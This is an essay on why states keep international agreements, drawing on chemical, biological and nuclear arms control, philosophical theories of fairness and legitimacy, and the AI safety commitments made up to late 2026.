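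The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest case for the enforcement view, since a great power signed a treaty, faced no inspection and cheated on an enormous scale. But the United States did not return to biological weapons when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, because it did not want them whatever Moscow did. So the convention seems to have constrained neither side much. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991, and soon left the programme. If many of his superiors shared that belief, inspection might have helped by reassuring them about the Americans as well as by exposing their own cheating, though the belief also suited people whose careers depended on the weapons.

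The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. Not all of this destruction was due to the treaty, since Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985.

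Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors helped to remove during the civil war, but it kept some back. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators publicly blamed the government within months. Russia then vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. The other members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

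Syria joined the treaty because of the threat of force, and inspection got most of its declared weapons out of the country, but neither stopped President Assad from using what was left. He was fighting for survival and had a protector on the Security Council, so he had little reason to worry about losing the trust of governments that already wanted him gone.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

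The treaty failed because the two governments' aims had changed, not because inspections had ended. President Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries near Russia were acquiring missiles of the kind the treaty banned, and some American officials wanted them for use against China. American intelligence found the Russian missile without inspectors, who would probably have missed it because they had been allowed to visit only listed sites. Even with this evidence, the United States could not find a penalty strong enough to make Moscow comply.

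A Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty ended differently. The treaty required each country to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. The United States spotted it by satellite in 1983, and for years the Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but made progress on new arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute over the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to pull the radar down.

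In both cases the United States detected the breach from a distance and used no force. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted new agreements with Washington, so American distrust hurt him. By 2014 Russia had seized Crimea, was already under sanctions, and expected little from the United States. This fits Hume's account of promising, in which distrust penalizes only people who still want help from others.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has the best record of the four, although many members think its terms unfair. It forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade or so, and today there are nine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear material that members declare. Most members would rather have no bomb if their neighbours have none either, and inspection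 helps to keep them confident that their neighbours have none. Countries such as Germany and Japan also have American protection, another reason they might not want a bomb.

Inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq, a treaty member, declared in the 1980s, but Iraq also had a large secret programme that came to light only after its defeat in 1991. Chayes and Chayes note that it had bought equipment from firms in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were trying to stop such sales. The agency has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept those powers.

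In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. After years of threats, aid and bargaining, the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it states what extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its bombs.

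Pressure worked much better on South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended on the United States for their defence, and in the 1970s it made them give up plans for plants that could have extracted plutonium. South Africa voluntarily dismantled six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspection then helped it convince others that the bombs were gone. Force has had mixed results. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with the inspectors.

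Across these cases, inspectors were good at confirming that willing states had disarmed, and they caught some of the unwilling ones. The outcome then depended on how much the cheating state needed the states that objected. Both halves of the enforcement view are therefore right about determined cheats. The view has more trouble explaining the large majority of members of the nuclear and chemical treaties, which have not cheated, as far as anyone knows, and have not come under much pressure.

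### Gas in the Second World War

States have also refrained from using a banned weapon in wartime without any inspectors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. All the main European powers entered the Second World War with gas or the means to make it. None of them used it on the battlefield against the others on any significant scale, although Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps.

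Fear of retaliation and doubts about gas as a weapon did more than law or good faith to keep Britain and Germany from using it on each other in the Second World War. Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in 1940. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany, and they advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate. Germany had invented nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Many officers on both sides also disliked gas because it slows an army down and blows back in the wind.

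States used gas on people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, when both countries were bound by the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas many times in China but avoided using it against American troops. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than respect for the treaty does.

The protocol could work without inspectors because soldiers know at once when they have been gassed. Each side could see whether the other was keeping its promise without knowing what weapons it had stored. A ban on using a weapon therefore needs much less verification than a ban on having one. Such a ban also leaves the weapon available for retaliation, which seems to have been the main reason the Europeans kept their word.

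### Warhead limits since February 2026

The end of New START has created a rare test of limits that have neither inspectors nor legal force. Since the treaty lapsed, the United States and Russia have had only each other's statements to rely on.

Russia and the United States have taken different positions on New START's limits. Russia has said it will stay within them as long as the United States does. President Trump turned down an extension on the day the treaty expired, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" in a post that NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026) quotes. Thomas DiNanno, the US official in charge of arms control, told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. According to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*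 (2026), China has about 600 warheads and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that Washington had declined Moscow's offer to keep the main limits and wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two sides were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in new initiatives for now.

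On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

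It is harder to establish what the two sides have done with their warheads, because they no longer exchange an agreed count. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side. These estimates are above the old limit of 1,550, but they do not show that either side has exceeded it, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

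Even while New START was in force, Russia and the United States disagreed about how many American launchers and bombers counted toward its limit. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an account from Russian state media, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States was 101 over. Most of these were 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 bombers that the United States said it had converted so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not accept the conversions, and such a dispute is hard to settle without inspecting the equipment.

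If both sides have stayed near the old limits, that only weakly supports the conventionalist account. Ten months is a short time, and it would probably take years to load spare warheads onto all the land-based missiles. Both forces were also built to fit the caps, so keeping to them has required little of either government, as it did under SALT II. Each side can also respond to an increase by the other with one of its own, which would count as a threat under the enforcement view.

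A harder test will come if Washington decides it needs more warheads because of China. Moscow would then have to judge whether the Americans had gone over the limit, and satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. New START's inspectors used to check that by choosing a missile and counting its warheads.

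## Whether fair terms and a given word move states

The Trump administration objected to New START's terms, to Russia's violations of the treaty and to its lack of limits on China. The claim that states keep agreements because they expect others to comply fairly could refer to any of these grievances, and Hume's theory explains some of them better than others.

### A promise, a share and the terms

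Suppose twenty coastal states agree to stop fishing a depleted stock of cod for five years. If one of them sends out its boats anyway, it has broken its word. A state that never signed breaks no promise by fishing once the cod recover, but it profits from the others' restraint without contributing. When fishing resumes, the twenty might divide the catch according to what each took in the past, which would give most of it to the fleets that depleted the stock. A poor state could keep its promise, do its share, and still think those terms unfair.

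Philosophers would say that the state that never signed has neglected a duty of fair play. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic statement of this duty in 1955, and John Rawls took it up in 1964. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains, people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. A free rider wrongs the other participants even if the enterprise survives. Hume's sensible knave, who cheats only when it does no noticeable damage, therefore still wrongs his neighbours, though he may not care.

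Robert Nozick objected that people could then impose duties on anybody by handing out benefits. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign every resident a day to run it. A resident who has enjoyed a few programmes but never agreed to take part surely does not have to give up a day. The philosopher A. John Simmons (not Beth Simmons, who studied monetary commitments) added that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it. A state outside the Montreal Protocol benefits from the treaty's protection of the ozone layer whether it wants to or not.

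David Lefkowitz agrees that only accepted benefits create a duty, but argues in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law* (2011) that many states do accept the benefits of international law. This is convincing for ambassadors' immunity, which a state has to invoke the law to get, but less so for the ozone layer. George Klosko drops the requirement of acceptance and asks instead whether the benefits are worth the effort of providing them, whether practically everybody needs them, and whether the scheme shares out benefits and burdens fairly. Under the last condition, a state might have no duty to do its share if the shares are unfair.

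### What Barry took from Hume

Brian Barry's 1980 Harvard lecture, *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, asks whether rich countries owe poor ones money as a matter of justice. Barry, who later read Hume as a theorist of prisoner's dilemmas, accepts Hume's point that a just act, unlike a kind one, makes sense only as part of a practice. If I help you because one good turn deserves another, I need some reason to think that you share the principle.

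Barry thinks international trade meets this condition. Firms that sell abroad usually don't fear default much more than firms that sell at home. Revolutionary governments often honour foreign contracts scrupulously while they remake the economy at home, because breaking the contracts would hurt them. He is less confident about war, where he thinks the strongest reasons for restraint are humanitarian and don't depend on what the enemy does.

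Barry then divides justice as reciprocity into keeping contracts, fair exchange and fair play. Hume's account directly supports the duty to keep contracts. It supports fair play reasonably well, since Barry thinks that duty applies only where a mutually beneficial practice already exists, and only as long as others comply. A state that cheats on a whaling agreement can be guilty of unfair play. If there is no agreement, Barry says, people who want one should appeal to its advantages, because there is no scheme yet in which states could do their share.

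Fair exchange is harder to judge. If a painter sells watercolours to a dealer for $50 each and the dealer resells them for $1,000, the painter is clearly getting too little. But Barry could not make sense of asking whether the price of oil was more just after exporters multiplied it in the 1970s than before. An exchange is also fair only if the parties own what they exchange, so a thief who sells a bicycle back to its owner is not dealing fairly, even at a reasonable price.

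So Barry needs a principle about who is entitled to what before people bargain. He proposes that everyone has an equal claim to things nobody has done anything to deserve, above all natural resources, and he recommends an international tax on extracting those resources. Hume's theory gives little support for this. His first rule, stability of possession, protects what people already hold, and his rule about promises then protects whatever bargain they make from that starting point. Cohen makes the same point in objecting that a mutually beneficial agreement may still be unjust.

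Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, warns against reducing Hume's account to mutual advantage, which he thinks explains only how property and promising began. Hume's account allows people to criticize a harsh treaty even if both sides signed it, because they can disapprove of it from the general point of view. But twenty states cannot work out from that disapproval how to divide a shared cod stock.

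Barry's principle also has a difficulty, since governments may not act on it. Barry and Matravers (1998), in *Justice, international*, consider the objection that obligations based on human equality demand more than anyone can reasonably ask in current political conditions. They answer that, if so, those conditions are incompatible with international justice. The answer is consistent, but Mackie wanted rules that people with ordinary motives could follow, and he would have thought it a poor recommendation.

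### What voters think of a broken word

Barry thought that moral ideas influence governments, and he cited foreign aid as evidence. In the United States, where people had defended aid almost entirely as serving the national interest, it had fallen below a fifth of one per cent of national product by 1980. Scandinavia and the Netherlands, where people presented aid as a moral duty, had increased theirs. But politicians may make moral appeals mainly where voters are already generous. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning messages to people at random.

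In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published an experiment with about 1,100 American adults. They read about a country that invades its neighbour while the American president stays out. Some were told that the president had first promised to stop the invader. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in that group, although the final decision was the same. The effect is substantial, but the experiment tested a threat rather than a treaty, and the respondents may have worried more about their country's credibility than about any wrong done to the victim.

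Later experiments tested whether international law changes public opinion. Adam Chilton reported in 2014 that Americans became slightly more willing to limit solitary confinement after reading that it violated human rights treaties. *Public Preferences for International Law* describes an experiment on a nationally representative sample in Japan. A breach usually both violates a commitment and departs from what other countries do, so the experiment tested the two separately. Some people learned that a Japanese practice, such as whaling, violated a binding commitment, while others learned that it was rare among developed countries. Learning about the commitment changed opinions more. People therefore seem to care about keeping a promise as well as doing what others do, at least when someone points out the promise.

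In a 2014 article, Tomz and Dustin Tingley used surveys about climate change in the United States and 25 other countries to study reciprocity. Few people wanted their own country to limit fossil fuels only if other countries did the same. Many more were willing to punish polluters with trade sanctions or public criticism, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty. Shutting violators out is also a form of reciprocity, and it does not require anyone to pollute in return. The results may therefore fit conventionalism, although a conventionalist might have expected conditional limits to be more popular than punishment, since a convention consists of people doing their part because others do.

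How people react to a breach also depends on whether they like the policy. Chaudoin (2012) showed respondents a decision about trade barriers, told some of them that the barriers were inconsistent with earlier agreements, and then asked what they thought about trade in general. In the version published in 2014, the broken agreement mattered most to people with no firm opinion on trade. People who already favoured or opposed protection mostly responded to the policy itself. This weakens the case that voters will enforce treaties, because those who follow an issue closely enough to notice a breach probably have firm views on it.

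*Strategies of Contestation* reports an experiment on breaches of the rules against torture, trade barriers and chemical weapons. The experiment found that a government can also soften the public's reaction by how it responds to an accusation, within limits set by what its own supporters want from foreign policy.

In *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, Chilton and Linos describe the theory behind most of this research, that leaders keep treaties because voters care whether they do. The experiments support the claim that voters care, but most don't test whether leaders respond. Respondents read one paragraph stating plainly that the law has been broken, whereas real voters hear the government deny it and hear about other issues, such as petrol prices. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors were still reporting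 that Iran was complying and polls suggested that most Americans wanted to stay in.

There is some evidence that politicians respond to public opinion. In 2020 Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported an experiment with current and former members of Israel's parliament, who were more willing to use military force when they read that the public supported it. But voters notice war, and opinion probably has less influence on a clause about missile inspections. It can have little influence in a country without free elections.

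### Fairness at the bargaining table

A sense of fairness might also affect the negotiators themselves. In *Fair is Fair*, Kertzer and Rathbun (2014) measured how much laboratory participants cared about other people's payoffs, then had them bargain and examined the size of the offers, whether the other side accepted, and how often the talks failed. "Prosocial" participants, who cared about the other side's payoff, were less likely than "proself" participants to exploit a strong position. But they could come to bargain just as hard if they kept meeting selfish partners.

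*Fair is Fair* also uses archives on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars to argue that the same difference helps explain why some pairs of negotiators reached agreement and others did not. The archives are an important addition because diplomats answer to a cabinet, while students dividing money in a laboratory do not. But they cannot settle the matter, because the historian has to infer a diplomat's disposition and his bargaining behavior from the same record.

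People in bargaining games often refuse a small share even though refusing leaves them with nothing. A state might do the same. If a river treaty gives one state nearly all the gain, voters in the other may resent the division so much that their government refuses to sign or looks for an excuse to leave. Terms that people see as unfair can therefore weaken a treaty that benefits everybody, even if there is no correct standard of fairness.

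But people disagree about what is fair. Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *What's Fair in International Politics?*, surveyed a national sample of Americans and found that some cared mainly about equality and others about equity, the idea that rewards should match contributions. Those who emphasised equity were far less likely to support American involvement abroad when other countries were not paying their share. Their view is close to Hart's duty of fair play. An American who holds it could object to an arms treaty that leaves out China, while one who cares about equality might accept the treaty if both parties had the same limit.

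*Fair Play?* (Brutger and Rathbun, 2020) reports another national survey, in which both equality and equity strongly influenced which trade deals Americans supported. But people objected more readily to an unequal deal when their own country got the worse of it, an attitude the paper calls "myopic fairness". If voters on both sides feel this way, each government will hear mainly complaints about the terms that favour the other.

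In *Bargaining over Weapons*, Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman examined ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations. They distinguished procedural justice, which concerns how the parties conduct the talks, from distributive justice, which concerns who gets what. Bilateral talks were much more effective when the parties followed principles of procedural justice, but there was no such effect in multilateral talks.

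The samples are small. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderate effect in the larger talks could easily have gone undetected. In the two-party talks, half of the cases accounted for most of the effect. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since governments that both want an agreement will probably treat each other more considerately. Finally, a negotiation counts as effective if it produces a good agreement, even if the parties later break it.

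### Rules that seem legitimate

The American lawyer Thomas Franck made a broader claim, that states tend to obey rules they see as legitimate even when nobody can force them to. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he defines legitimacy as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because it was made and applied by the "right process". He treats this separately from whether the rule distributes benefits justly. Iranian militants who seized American diplomats in 1979 pointed out that the embassy had helped the Shah's brutal secret police. Neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice was inclined to consider whether this mitigated the breach, because the rule of diplomatic immunity was too old and too important.

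Franck lists four signs that a rule is legitimate: it is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, treats like cases alike, and fits the community's accepted rules for making rules. To illustrate clarity, he compares two treaties about who controls the seabed near a coast. The 1958 treaty extended a state's rights to a depth of 200 metres, or further if it could exploit the resources there, so the limit moved as drilling improved. The 1982 treaty set the limit by distances and measurements, which left states much less room to interpret the rule in their own favour.

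His best example comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s. When the United States accepted the court's jurisdiction, it had excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States". The United States could therefore have ended the case by declaring that mining Nicaragua's harbours was a domestic matter. Its lawyers declined to make such an absurd claim and lost the case using weaker arguments that the court was free to reject.

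A sceptic can accept the story and explain it by interest, since the lawyers may have wanted to avoid ridicule that would have hurt their country's reputation and their own. After losing on jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part in the case, and it did not comply with the 1986 judgment. So the rule influenced which arguments American officials were willing to make much more than it influenced what their government did.

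Franck's theory would also be circular if obedience were the only evidence that a rule is legitimate. He can partly avoid this, since anyone can judge how clear or old a rule is before finding out who obeys it. But breaches of a clear rule are also easier to detect, so if states obey clear rules more often than vague ones, that supports the enforcement view as much as Franck's.

Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, thinks every theory of compliance has trouble establishing why states comply. A state may obey because it fears punishment, because obeying benefits it, or because it believes the rule deserves obedience, and its conduct will look the same in each case. Leaders' explanations are unreliable, since leaders may want to seem either principled or tough. Hurd replies to sceptics that nobody has proved that states comply out of self-interest either, so there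 is no reason to treat self-interest as the default explanation.

The dispute is partly about how to define self-interest. Keohane (2002), in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, includes an interest in being thought well of and in thinking well of oneself. A government that keeps its word out of pride then acts from self-interest, which leaves little for Franck to explain. Hurd uses a narrower definition, on which a self-interested state values a rule only for what it gains and is ready to drop it for a better option. This definition at least yields the prediction that a state that regards a rule as legitimate should not reconsider whether to follow it every time its gains from the rule change.

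### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has provoked complaints about its terms and about broken promises. It allows only the five members that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them. In return for the others' restraint, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that this requires members to conclude the negotiations as well as hold them.

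Many states without nuclear weapons say that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their part of the bargain. The five can answer that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now. Some of the cuts did not require a treaty. *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy* (2013) describes how Presidents Bush and Gorbachev greatly reduced their short-range nuclear weapons through coordinated declarations in 1991, and how Britain and France then made their own cuts although they had taken no part in the talks.

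The critics reply that the United States and Russia cut weapons they no longer wanted after the Cold War. China's arsenal is growing, all five states are modernising their forces, and they have never negotiated together on eliminating their nuclear weapons. The critics have the stronger case if Article VI means what the court said. But the article sets no deadline and no numbers, so a government can claim for decades that it is complying. The ban on acquiring a bomb is much clearer, and states have complied with it much better. Franck would expect that, but it also fits the enforcement view, because inspectors check on the states without the bomb and nobody can penalise the five.

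India objected to the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and refused to join. In 1998 its government defended its nuclear tests by calling the system "nuclear apartheid". The complaint may well have been sincere. But India had also lost a war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb two years later, so India would have had reason to want one even under a treaty that treated all states equally.

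There is little sign that resentment has led members to break the ban. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret programmes, but they had powerful enemies, and it is hard to believe that any would have stopped if the five had negotiated harder. In 1995 the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, so they could no longer threaten to let it expire. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, and more than 70 have since joined it while remaining bound by the old one.

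Hume's account explains this fairly well. A state without nuclear weapons benefits from the treaty mainly through its neighbours' restraint. Its grievance is against the five nuclear-armed members, but a breach would mostly harm others. If Brazil built a bomb to protest against the American arsenal, it would alarm Argentina and do nothing to disarm the United States.

Resentment seems to have had more effect on what states will agree to next. Brazil declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it has not accepted the wider inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency began to seek in the 1990s. Fairness may not be the whole explanation, since Brazil had already covered up parts of its uranium centrifuges during inspections in 2004, saying that it needed to protect its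 technology.

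## International commitments on AI made so far without verification

None of the existing agreements on AI lets one state inspect another, so no state has had to cover anything before inspectors came, as Brazil did with its centrifuges.

Governments began making joint promises about frontier AI in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on the technology's risks. Six months later in Seoul, 27 states and the EU promised to work out red lines for severe risks and hoped to have proposals ready for a Paris summit in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Paris summit produced no agreed red lines. The United States and Britain refused to sign even its general statement, which Britain said lacked "practical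 clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

Sixteen companies had also promised in Seoul to publish, by the Paris summit, how they would handle severe risks from their models. Several of the largest did so, some only days before the summit. Their promise had a deadline, and anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had complied. The governments' promise was much vaguer, and they faced no obvious consequences for failing to keep it.

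### A treaty waiting for ratifications

Only one of the main commitments on AI is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Among other things, its parties must make sure that AI systems do not undermine democratic institutions, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

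The convention does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months later, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. They include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. By late October only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed under President Biden but now looks unlikely to ratify. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

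If the convention enters into force, breaches will often be hard to establish. People can disagree for years about whether a government has let AI undermine democratic institutions. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence, so a secret military AI programme would probably not breach it.

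Each party to the convention must report on its own performance to a conference of the parties and have some independent oversight at home. Parties that disagree about what the convention requires are supposed to negotiate. In Poirier and Hoffman's survey, oversight mechanisms made no difference on average. People in the EU will have better protection, because the EU is carrying out the convention through its own AI Act, which regulators can enforce with fines. But the EU passed that law before it ratified the convention, so little of this protection is due to the convention.

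### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Geneva channel then lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Official talks on AI had not resumed by May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

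The two presidents met again in Washington in September, and their governments described the outcome differently in statements quoted in War on the Rocks (2026). The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In its account of the leaders' meeting, China said more cautiously that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

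Until someone defines an incident, it is hard to say that a government has failed to report one. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

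Suppose an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital. If Washington admits it, the embarrassment and the secrets it has to reveal do it 2 units of harm. If it keeps quiet and Beijing traces the attack and thinks it was deliberate, the quarrel does Washington 10 units of harm. Washington is then better off admitting it only if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that Beijing will trace the attack. So even a telephone line works better if each side is good at tracing attacks.

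A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also want to call it an accident. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over records of what the agent did, and Beijing could learn from them how American systems work. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Coe and Vaynman described a similar problem with inspectors at missile bases.

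In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding about AI in war. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He also said, more narrowly, that AI should not independently authorize major military operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

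The two versions differ a good deal. Many American warships carry a gun called Phalanx that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without anyone approving the shot. Using it might breach the broad version, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement, but would not breach the narrow one. An officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in an hour is also involved, but few people would find that level of involvement reassuring.

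Outsiders could rarely detect a breach, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. The understanding also seems to add little to existing US policy, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If both armies keep a person in charge of major operations, they may be doing so because generals dislike giving up control.

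### Confidence-building and arms control

A War on the Rocks article published before the Shenzhen meeting argues that the September steps are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Arms control limits what states may build or deploy, and often includes some way to check compliance. Confidence-building measures are non-binding steps that help rivals see what each other is doing and talk more easily, so that neither starts a war by mistake. The dialogue and the incident channel would not slow AI research in either country or change which is ahead.

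On this view, the two countries can compete over AI and still share an interest in the channel. According to the article, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between them in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A limit on AI would make each government give up something it wants, while a channel helps both avoid a war that presumably neither wants. VOA reported the analyst Chris McGuire's suggestion that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

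The Cold War provides some encouraging precedents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The article's most useful example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, although it is legally binding and so does not quite fit the definition. It forbids the American and Soviet (now Russian) navies to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. A captain knows of a breach as soon as a gun is pointed at his ship, just as soldiers know when poison gas is used against them. The agreement had no inspectors or fines, but the two navies met nearly every year to go through their complaints.

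These measures are also easy to abandon. Under a European agreement called the Vienna Document, states exchange information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop providing its own. The same year, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the American defence secretary. The War on the Rocks article suggests that such lapses can be useful, because a departure from expected behaviour may be an early warning of trouble. A lapse can serve this purpose only if the measure has lasted long enough for people to know what to expect.

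### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, joined them, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). According to the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks".

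According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Together, the signatories promised to report serious incidents and publish the results of evaluations, except sensitive ones, in a shared public repository.

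Anybody can check some of these promises, such as whether the repository exists in two years. But according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies promise outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company could refuse it by saying that it was not appropriate. Perhaps only a company's engineers know whether its shutdown mechanism works, and the whistleblower channels may turn out to be the closest thing to inspection in the document.

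Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked any means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, liked what the statement said but argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". "Never" is too strong, given that several companies kept the promise they made in Seoul. But publishing a policy cost them little, far less than letting outsiders delay a profitable product would.

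The United States, China, Google and Meta are the most important non-signatories, although the American treasury secretary attended the meeting. Companies that signed therefore have to compete with some that have promised nothing.

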